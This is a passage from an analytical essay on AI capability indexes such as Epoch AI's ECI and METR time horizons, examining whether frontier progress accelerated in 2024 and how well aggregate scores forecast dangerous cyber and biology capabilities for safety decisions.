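| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | 6 points (non-reasoning models) | 14 points (reasoning models) | 2.2 |

The bend comes slightly too early to fit the usual explanation, the arrival of reasoning models. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on September 12, 2024, while the 90 percent interval for the bend's date ends on August 19. The method may explain part of the mismatch. On the day o1-mini appeared, the line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for other models. Two joined lines can't show a sudden jump, so the best fit may bend before it.

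The slow rate for non-reasoning models also depends heavily on GPT-4. It came out in March 2023, and the next frontier model in the data, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points higher almost a year later. If the line starts at Claude 3 Opus instead, the published scores give a rate of about 11 points a year, and the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Either progress was already speeding up in early 2024, before reasoning models existed, or GPT-4 was unusually capable for its time. In both cases, reasoning models explain less of the acceleration than the rates of 14 and 6 points a year suggest.

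### What the paper's own checks cover

Ho and colleagues varied most of their choices. The estimated capabilities changed very little when they used a different benchmark to set the zero and unit of the scale, or a different minimum number of benchmarks per model. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the average speed to 0.42 units a year, but the estimates still showed an acceleration of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

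They also removed random sets of benchmarks 100 times. The median speed was 0.54 units a year, and 95 percent of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that the average speed doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about the acceleration, because they didn't report whether the acceleration still appeared after the removals. Random removal also keeps the balance of old and new benchmarks about the same on average, so it can't show what happens when that balance changes.

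Another check compared benchmarks from 2024 or later on which leading developers had reported scores with those on which they hadn't. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first set, a difference that random splits of the benchmarks often matched or exceeded. This is some evidence against large distortions from developers targeting particular tests. But the check compares levels of capability rather than rates of progress, and it can't detect a bias that all recent benchmarks share.

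### Did the scale turn towards the new models?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the acceleration may come from such a bias. The number of new benchmarks grew quickly from 2024 on, and he describes them as mostly tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. If so, the meaning of "general capability" would have shifted toward reasoning just as models got better at it.

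The release dates support the first part of this. Ho and colleagues list 22 benchmarks from 2024 or 2025 and only one from 2023. The second part is less clear, because the new benchmarks also include tests of story writing and video understanding.

Suppose that general ability rises by one unit a year throughout, and that from 2024 a separate reasoning skill does too. Old benchmarks measure only general ability, while new ones measure the sum of both. Models tested only on new benchmarks then seem to improve by two units a year, and the index shows progress doubling in speed. Results from models tested on both kinds of benchmark could reveal the problem, because those models would gain twice as much on the new benchmarks as on the old. The fit could then give the new benchmarks a discrimination of 2 and leave the speed at one unit a year. But if those models already score near the maximum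 on the old benchmarks, it is hard to tell from their scores on them how much they have gained.

Lewis therefore looked at the fitted discriminations. Benchmarks from 2024 onward average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, or about twice when the fit doesn't penalize large discriminations. He takes this as a sign that the scale may have rotated.

However, higher discrimination doesn't by itself mean that the index overstates progress, because it makes the same gain in score count for less capability. A rise from 27 to 73 percent corresponds to 2 units of capability when α is 1, but only 1.3 when α is 1.5. The index therefore already attributes part of the faster rise in scores to the benchmarks. Since α(C − D) grows at α times the speed of C, it grows about 1.5 × 1.95, or 2.9, times as fast on a typical newer benchmark as it used to on older ones. Models would have sped up almost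 threefold if the newer benchmarks really had the same discrimination as the old, and not at all if they had 2.9 times as much. These figures are rough, because the 1.5 compares simple averages and comes from a different version of the data, but they show that the index could either overstate or understate the speed-up.

Lewis calls his evidence "far from conclusive". He acknowledges that newer benchmarks may really be more discriminating, in which case the method handles them correctly. He also suggests that because most of the results in the index come from recent models, benchmarks that are much easier or much harder may show low discrimination, since nearly all their scores are close to the maximum or to zero.

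His more basic objection is that the S-shaped curve sets the size of every step on the scale, because the data can't. On every benchmark, after allowing for difficulty and discrimination, the curve makes a rise from 50 to 73 percent worth as much capability as a rise from 73 to 88. The exact curve may not matter much. When Ho and colleagues replaced it with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the fit was practically as good, and Lewis expects most reasonable curves to give a similar overall trend.

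The assumption that the curve relating ability to score has the same shape for every benchmark matters more. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the scores would determine only the order of the models. Frontier scores rise over time by definition, so an analyst could stretch or squeeze the ability scale until progress formed a straight line, with no acceleration in 2024. The version of the ECI with four abilities also uses the same curve shape for every benchmark, so the speed of progress it measures still depends on this assumption.

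Epoch AI treats the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. People's impressions don't clearly support the claim that equal gains are equally impressive. In an extended version of the index, Ho and colleagues found that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was more than 1.5 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people were less impressed by it. They suggest this could be because more releases came between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual, or because the estimates for early models are unreliable.

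### Time horizons and their own join

The main outside evidence for the acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates each model's chance of success as

σ(a(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs and a is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. If a is 1 (with natural logarithms), a model with a horizon of one hour completes 67 percent of half-hour tasks and 33 percent of two-hour tasks. Unlike the ECI, this method doesn't have to infer difficulty from the models' scores, because METR measures it with a clock.

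Time horizons and the ECI mostly describe the same progress in different units, although time horizons have grown exponentially and the ECI has risen in roughly straight lines. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 293 to 719 minutes, or 1.3 doublings, while the ECI rose by 5 points. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Analysts therefore use the logarithm of the horizon when they look for acceleration.

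Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating their capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Using this line, the ECI slopes imply that horizons doubled every 6.4 months before the bend and every 3.3 months after it. METR's own data suggest a change from about 7 months to 4. The high R² doesn't confirm the acceleration, though, because steady progress on both measures would also produce a strong correlation.

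According to Lewis, the time horizon may have a bend for the same reason as the ECI. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single actions, while most of the others are longer software assignments. Models' overall success rate began to rise faster once it reached about 25 percent, the point where the short tasks end and the long ones begin. Long tasks resemble chains of single actions, so small differences in reliability on each step compound. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes 36 percent of 20-step tasks, while one that does so 98 percent of the time completes 67 percent. Steady improvement could therefore raise scores slowly on the short tasks and quickly on the long ones.

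This explains a bend in the success rate better than a bend in the horizon. The horizon depends on where a model's success curve crosses 50 percent, not on how steep the curve is. For steady progress to look like an acceleration in the horizon, doubling a task's length would also have to add less difficulty among long tasks than among short ones. Lewis doesn't test this directly.

He does show that the join can distort the horizon in another way, because METR fits a single curve to both kinds of task. When the data are changed so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed, its horizon falls by about 25 percent, even though the model has only done better. The perfect scores on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length. This is a flaw, but a 25 percent drop is only 0.4 doublings. In a year, the horizon doubles 3 times if each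 doubling takes four months and 1.7 times if each takes seven, so a distortion of this size would explain about a third of the difference between the two rates over one year.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of programming tasks. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. For the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

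Epoch AI explains the WeirdML result by noting that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. Lewis reads the same results as support for his account. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so the mix of tests can't shift over time. The mathematics index combines old and new tests, and its only benchmark from before 2024 has 30 to 40 percent lower discrimination than the others. Both explanations predict an acceleration in the same three measures, so this comparison doesn't distinguish between them.

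The benchmark mix limits how far the finding of acceleration extends. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing faster progress concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Even if the acceleration is real, progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to grade.

Comparing trends in separate subjects would help, but the published subject scores aren't suitable. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* takes each benchmark's difficulty and discrimination from the general index. This keeps the scores comparable, but according to the page, it also means they can't be used to measure long-term trends by subject.

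A more direct test would score each model only on benchmarks older than the model, because nobody could have designed those benchmarks around its particular strengths. However, strong models score near the maximum on many old benchmarks, and developers have had time to train for them. A second option is to let a benchmark's discrimination differ between models released before and after it. A third is to use only benchmarks with similar discrimination, or only those that cover the range of capability around the 2024 bend.

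Lewis hasn't run these tests. He expects that restricting the index to older benchmarks would shrink the acceleration only slightly. He wouldn't count that as proof that the acceleration is real, because the curve's assumed shape would still determine the size of every step. If the acceleration disappeared, he would consider that much stronger evidence against it. But removing benchmarks also makes the data noisier, so the acceleration could disappear just because too few results were left to detect it.

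## Can aggregate scores forecast dangerous capabilities?

Developers and governments want to know in advance when models will be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research. Direct tests of these abilities are expensive, and some need experts with rare skills. An index such as the ECI costs much less because it reuses existing benchmark results for hundreds of models. Whether it can replace direct tests depends on how closely the dangerous ability correlates with the general factor, and on what decisions people want to base on the forecast.

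### A predicted part and a remainder

Suppose evaluators have a test of some dangerous ability, and they standardize both its scores and the models' positions on the general factor. Each model's test score then splits into two parts:

D = rG + e

Here D is the score on the dangerous-capability test, G is the position on the factor, r is the correlation between the two, and e is the part of D that the factor doesn't predict. The standard deviation of e is √(1 − r²).

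If the frontier gains one standard deviation of the factor each year, the predicted part of D rises by r a year. A model with a remainder of e therefore crosses a danger threshold e / r years earlier than the factor suggests. If the remainders are normally distributed, 95 percent of crossings happen within

1.96 × √(1 − r²) / r

years of the forecast date. In the earlier battery of five maths tests and one cyber test, the first component correlated 0.82 with the cyber test under Epoch AI's median correlations and 0.41 under the weaker, invented ones. The error is about 1.4 years either way in the first case and 4.4 years in the second.

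| Correlation with the factor | Variance predicted | Standard deviation of the remainder | Error in the date, either way (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.6 years |
| 0.82 | 67% | 0.57 | 1.4 years |
| 0.58 | 34% | 0.81 | 2.8 years |
| 0.41 | 17% | 0.91 | 4.4 years |

Halving the correlation from 0.82 to 0.41 triples the error, because the remainder gets larger and the predicted part also rises more slowly.

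These errors apply only if the analyst knows how fast the frontier will move. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, cites a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. At the faster rate, a threshold three doublings away would be one year off instead of two.

The forecast date is also for an average frontier model, while policymakers care about the first model to cross the threshold. Suppose five developers have models with equal factor scores and unrelated remainders. The largest of the five remainders averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The first crossing then comes about 0.8 years before the forecast date if r is 0.82, and 2.6 years before it if r is 0.41.

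### Why pooled correlations make the error look too small

Correlations from data spanning several years can't simply be looked up in the table above. Suppose that among models released at the same time, the factor has a standard deviation of 1 and correlates 0.58 with the dangerous-capability test. If the frontier gains 1 a year on the factor, the error is 2.8 years.

If the sample covers models released evenly over six years, progress over that period adds 6² / 12 = 3 to the factor's variance. The factor's standard deviation doubles to 2, and its correlation with the dangerous-capability test rises to 0.82. The factor predicts the test no better than before, but an analyst who looks up 0.82 would report an error of 1.4 years.

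The mistake is in the units. The frontier takes two years to gain one standard deviation in the pooled table, so the error has to be doubled, from 1.4 to 2.8 years.

If general and dangerous capabilities correlate only because both rise over time, knowing that a new model is unusually strong for its release date does not help predict whether it is unusually dangerous.

### Forecasts from weaker to stronger models

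In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the three principal components of their standard benchmarks to predict how models would do on other tasks:

accuracy = σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α)

The s's are a model's scores on the three components, the β's and α are fitted separately for each task, and σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses.

Ruan and colleagues first tried this on four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that weaker models fail almost completely and stronger ones suddenly succeed. The tasks were three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the accuracy of 30 models trained with more. Many of the weaker models were already near-perfect at arithmetic, so for the arithmetic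 tasks Ruan and colleagues lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and calculated the components without GSM8K.

The curves often located the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply, even when fitted to models that scored only slightly above chance. They predicted the stronger models' scores much better than curves based on training compute did. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

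Their agent forecasts are closer to the abilities that safety teams worry about but rest on less evidence. They held out the top tenth of models on two collections of agent tasks, which left GPT-4 and Claude 2 to predict on one and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were accurate, but there were only three. The programming test HumanEval had a large weight in both forecasts, so a single general score might have predicted less accurately than the three components they used.

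These forecasts also used the stronger models' actual scores on standard benchmarks. A forecast of next year's models would have to predict those scores too. The method is better suited to a developer who has run the standard benchmarks on a new model and wants to estimate its agent score before paying for the agent tests.

Later work gives the approach mixed support. In Kearns's comparison on BBH tasks, it predicted the strongest scores much better than model size did. But Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, argue that it fits poorly and predicts weakly because it needs separate coefficients for each model family to link training compute to capabilities. Their model gives each family a starting level on several skills and lets model size and training data raise each skill at its own rate. On 12 benchmarks from the Open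 LLM Leaderboard, they found that separate patterns for each skill described the scores better than a single aggregate law.

If skills improve at different rates, a forecast based on one aggregate score can fit today's models but become less accurate as models get larger. A dangerous skill that improves faster than average would appear earlier than forecast.

### General capability and hazardous knowledge

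*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared a general factor with tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers extracted the first component from 26 chat models' scores on 12 standard benchmarks. This component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in those scores. They correlated it with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

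| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with general capability | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemical security | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The paper prints these correlations as negative because it reverses the WMDP scores, so that a higher score means a safer model.

A component that accounts for 70.8 percent of the variance has a typical correlation of √0.708, or about 0.84, with the benchmarks in its battery. WMDP wasn't in the battery, but its correlations with the component are about as high. Hazardous knowledge, as WMDP measures it, therefore seems to behave much like the ordinary knowledge and reasoning that standard benchmarks test.

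However, training compute predicted the WMDP scores at least as well as the general factor did, so the correlations may mostly reflect that larger models know more about everything. The sample also covered a wide range of sizes, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which has well over 100 billion. If the models had varied half as much on the factor, a correlation of 0.86 would have fallen to about 0.64. WMDP also tests only whether a model can answer questions about a hazardous subject, which is easier than carrying out a project in it.

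The general factor predicted much less well whether models resist misuse. Ren and colleagues tested the models against three kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). Resistance correlated with general capability at −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, easier to misuse. With 26 models, though, two of the three correlations could easily be due to chance. The harm a released model could do depends on its safeguards as well as its knowledge, and an aggregate capability score gives little information about the safeguards.

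### Cyber tests and the Mythos jump

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the 2026 audit, reports the highest share of variance explained by a single component in cybersecurity, 95 percent across 23 tasks. This figure can't support forecasts of cyber ability because the audit covers only ten models and the layout of its table seems to have removed the models' differences in overall strength. Four of its eight benchmarks also consist almost entirely of knowledge questions, so they measure something closer to the knowledge WMDP tests than to hacking ability.

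The same audit shows how unreliable a direct test can be. In each of two pairs of tasks with similar content, the two tasks ranked the ten models quite differently (Kendall's tau of 0.29 and 0.24), disagreeing on the order of more than a third of model pairs. This was mostly because one task gave partial credit and the other didn't, or because they treated alternative names differently. With ten models, tau values that low are hard to distinguish from no agreement.

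In another case, a benchmark's software cut off each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software recorded empty answers. Fixing this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. A safety team relying on the original result would have concluded that a capable model knew almost nothing about the subject. A general score could have exposed the error, because the result would have been far below what we would predict from the model's other scores.

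Tests in which models attack simulated or real software provide better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified version of its method for single-domain scores. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, the ability to take advantage of a known software weakness. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

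An error this large is not unusual for a forecast from a general factor. Even with a correlation of 0.82, one standard deviation of error is about eight months, so roughly one model in five would be seven or more months ahead of its forecast, which is a long time for someone who has to prepare defences.

How much of the jump a general score would have predicted depends on which models define the trend. When Anthropic later released Claude Opus 4.7, it put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its own earlier models on a general index. That trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead, and most of its seven-month lead in cyber could reflect a jump in general capability. But Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* recounts an analysis by Ramez Naam that also included other developers' models. Naam found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend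 but not the industry's, because Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. If he is right, general capability explains little of the lead in cyber, but Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the analysis was meaningful.

The set of benchmarks also affected how large the jump looked. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare them. The gap became clear after harder tests came out, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Some early comparisons also used a weaker, internal version of Mythos Preview. Someone who had built the same index in April would probably have underestimated the model.

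Finding unknown weaknesses in software is a separate ability from exploiting them, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for it. Without one, an index has no useful score to forecast, and counts of discovered weaknesses aren't a substitute. At 21 organizations, the number of serious weaknesses on record rose to 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. That could reflect better models or more searching, since Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in free usage. On curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

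Results also differed within cybersecurity. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on self-contained hacking challenges but significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Averaging the two would make the improvement on multi-step attacks look smaller.

### Small changes in the score, large changes in danger

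Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, helps test how closely cyber ability follows general capability. In the model's system card, a report on tests and risks published with the release, Anthropic says that it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill at them probably came from general improvements. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index, statistically indistinguishable from the 161.3 of Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. Each model attempted 41 ExploitBench tasks five times under each of two conditions. The benchmark gives partial credit for up to 16 steps towards a full exploit.

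| Model | Average steps completed, when prompted to keep trying | Full exploits, both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |

Opus 5's cyber ability was much closer to Mythos 5's than to Opus 4.8's, as its general score would suggest. This supports the idea that cyber ability improves with general ability, at least in models from one developer. Still, the general score didn't fully predict danger. Mythos 5 produced a third more full exploits than Opus 5, though their general scores were practically the same.

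The table also shows why thresholds are hard to forecast. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average number of steps nearly doubled, but full exploits rose from 2 to 99. A full exploit requires every step to succeed, so it stays rare until a model is good at all of them. A forecaster who saw only the count of full exploits would have had almost no warning of the jump, while partial credit showed that Opus 4.8 was already about a third of the way to a full exploit. Wiblin argues more generally in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a steady trend in scores is compatible with a sudden jump in practical impact.

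### An aggregate score in Anthropic's safety decisions

Anthropic includes an aggregate score in its published risk assessments. The system card for Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adapts Epoch AI's method. Anthropic fitted it to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so the results aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

Anthropic uses AECI scores to help decide whether a model has crossed its policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost or if AI caused a dramatic acceleration in progress. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines to its frontier models' scores, much as Ho and colleagues had done with their own scores. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where they met.

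The range is wide because the fit includes few models. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with one breakpoint and from 15.7 to 67.4 with another. The steepest line covers only about two months, so an error of a few points in one model's score could change its slope drastically. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was relatively stable, but it named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain.

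Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, based on evidence other than the index. It interviewed the people behind the main advances and attributed those advances to human research. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, partly because research also needs computing power. The most important evidence was that in daily use, the model didn't seem close to replacing senior researchers. Outsiders can't check much of this evidence, but they can rebuild an index from public scores.

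Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the apparent acceleration at Mythos Preview as a one-time jump that raised the trend line without making it steeper. Extending the two steeper lines from April to September would have overestimated the frontier by about 5 points with the gentler one and about 21 with the other. The 5-point error is hard to detect because the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 158.2 to 169.0.

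The index also did not show some changes in particular skills. Mythos 5.1 was on the same general trend as other recent models, but METR found that it did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in specific skills relevant to AI research, and thought that Anthropic might have trained the model for similar tasks. On two tests that required more judgement, the model was still below expert level.

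The aggregate trend mattered even less to the decision about biology. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model's ability in AI research was on the expected trend, but that its judgement that the model couldn't replace rare expertise in developing novel weapons had become much less clear. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called its automated biology tests necessary but not sufficient and added assessments by experts and non-experts. In these assessments, the model produced weak original ideas and impractical plans, and showed poor strategic judgement. Standard benchmarks rarely test for these weaknesses, so a higher aggregate score wouldn't show whether the model had overcome them.

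### Deciding when to test, and ruling out danger

An aggregate score can give useful early warning even when its forecasts are imprecise, because a false alarm leads only to an extra round of testing. If the correlation among models of the same age is 0.82, evaluators would have to start testing 1.4 years before the forecast date to be early for 97.5 percent of crossings. If it is 0.41, they would have to start 4.4 years before, which in practice means testing every frontier model. Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal to identify high-impact models by a first component would use the score as this kind of trigger, since it determines which developers have extra duties, not whether their models are safe.

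Scores can also help estimate how long defenders have before a capability spreads. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored about the same on cyber benchmarks as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. With that lag, open models would come near the level of Mythos Preview in October or November. In the November issue of the same newsletter, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. This result is consistent with the estimated timing, although the test differed from those that Mythos Preview took.

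Ruling out a danger is much harder. If a model's general score predicts a cyber test result one standard deviation below a danger threshold, the model still has a 4 percent chance of being above the threshold when the correlation between the two scores is 0.82, and a 14 percent chance when it is 0.41. A developer could be 99 percent confident that a model is below the threshold only if the forecast crossing were at least 1.6 years away in the first case and 5.2 years away in the second. An aggregate score might therefore give some reassurance about models far behind the frontier, but not about the models that developers wrote the thresholds for.

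Even these probabilities apply only if the next model resembles those in the data. They wouldn't apply to a model trained specifically for cybersecurity, as four of the ten models in the cyber audit were. Detecting such specialization requires testing the model in that domain.

A domain test can rule out a danger when it is hard enough and the model fails despite a serious attempt to get its best performance. Anthropic used to rely on a set of AI research tasks in this way, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't speed up research much. Opus 5 exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two, so Anthropic no longer uses the tasks to rule out that danger. It has since built a test from problems its own engineers had solved, and expects a model that could replace its research staff to score at least 85 percent. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model can't replace the research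 staff, and no AECI score can provide such evidence.

The case for aggregates is strongest when such tests are saturated, faulty or missing, because an index can still use results from many other benchmarks. But saturation affects indexes too, and there is already a shortage of benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview. An index also can't show whether a dangerous skill is ahead of the others.

Developers could measure how much of a domain score the general score fails to predict. Before testing a new model's cyber or biology capabilities, they would predict its score from its general score and publish the prediction with an error range. After a dozen releases, they could estimate the forecast error for current models directly from the gaps between predicted and actual scores, avoiding the inflated correlation that comes from pooling models released over several years. They would also have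 reason to check the test for faults if a model scored far below its prediction, and to test the model further before release if it scored far above.
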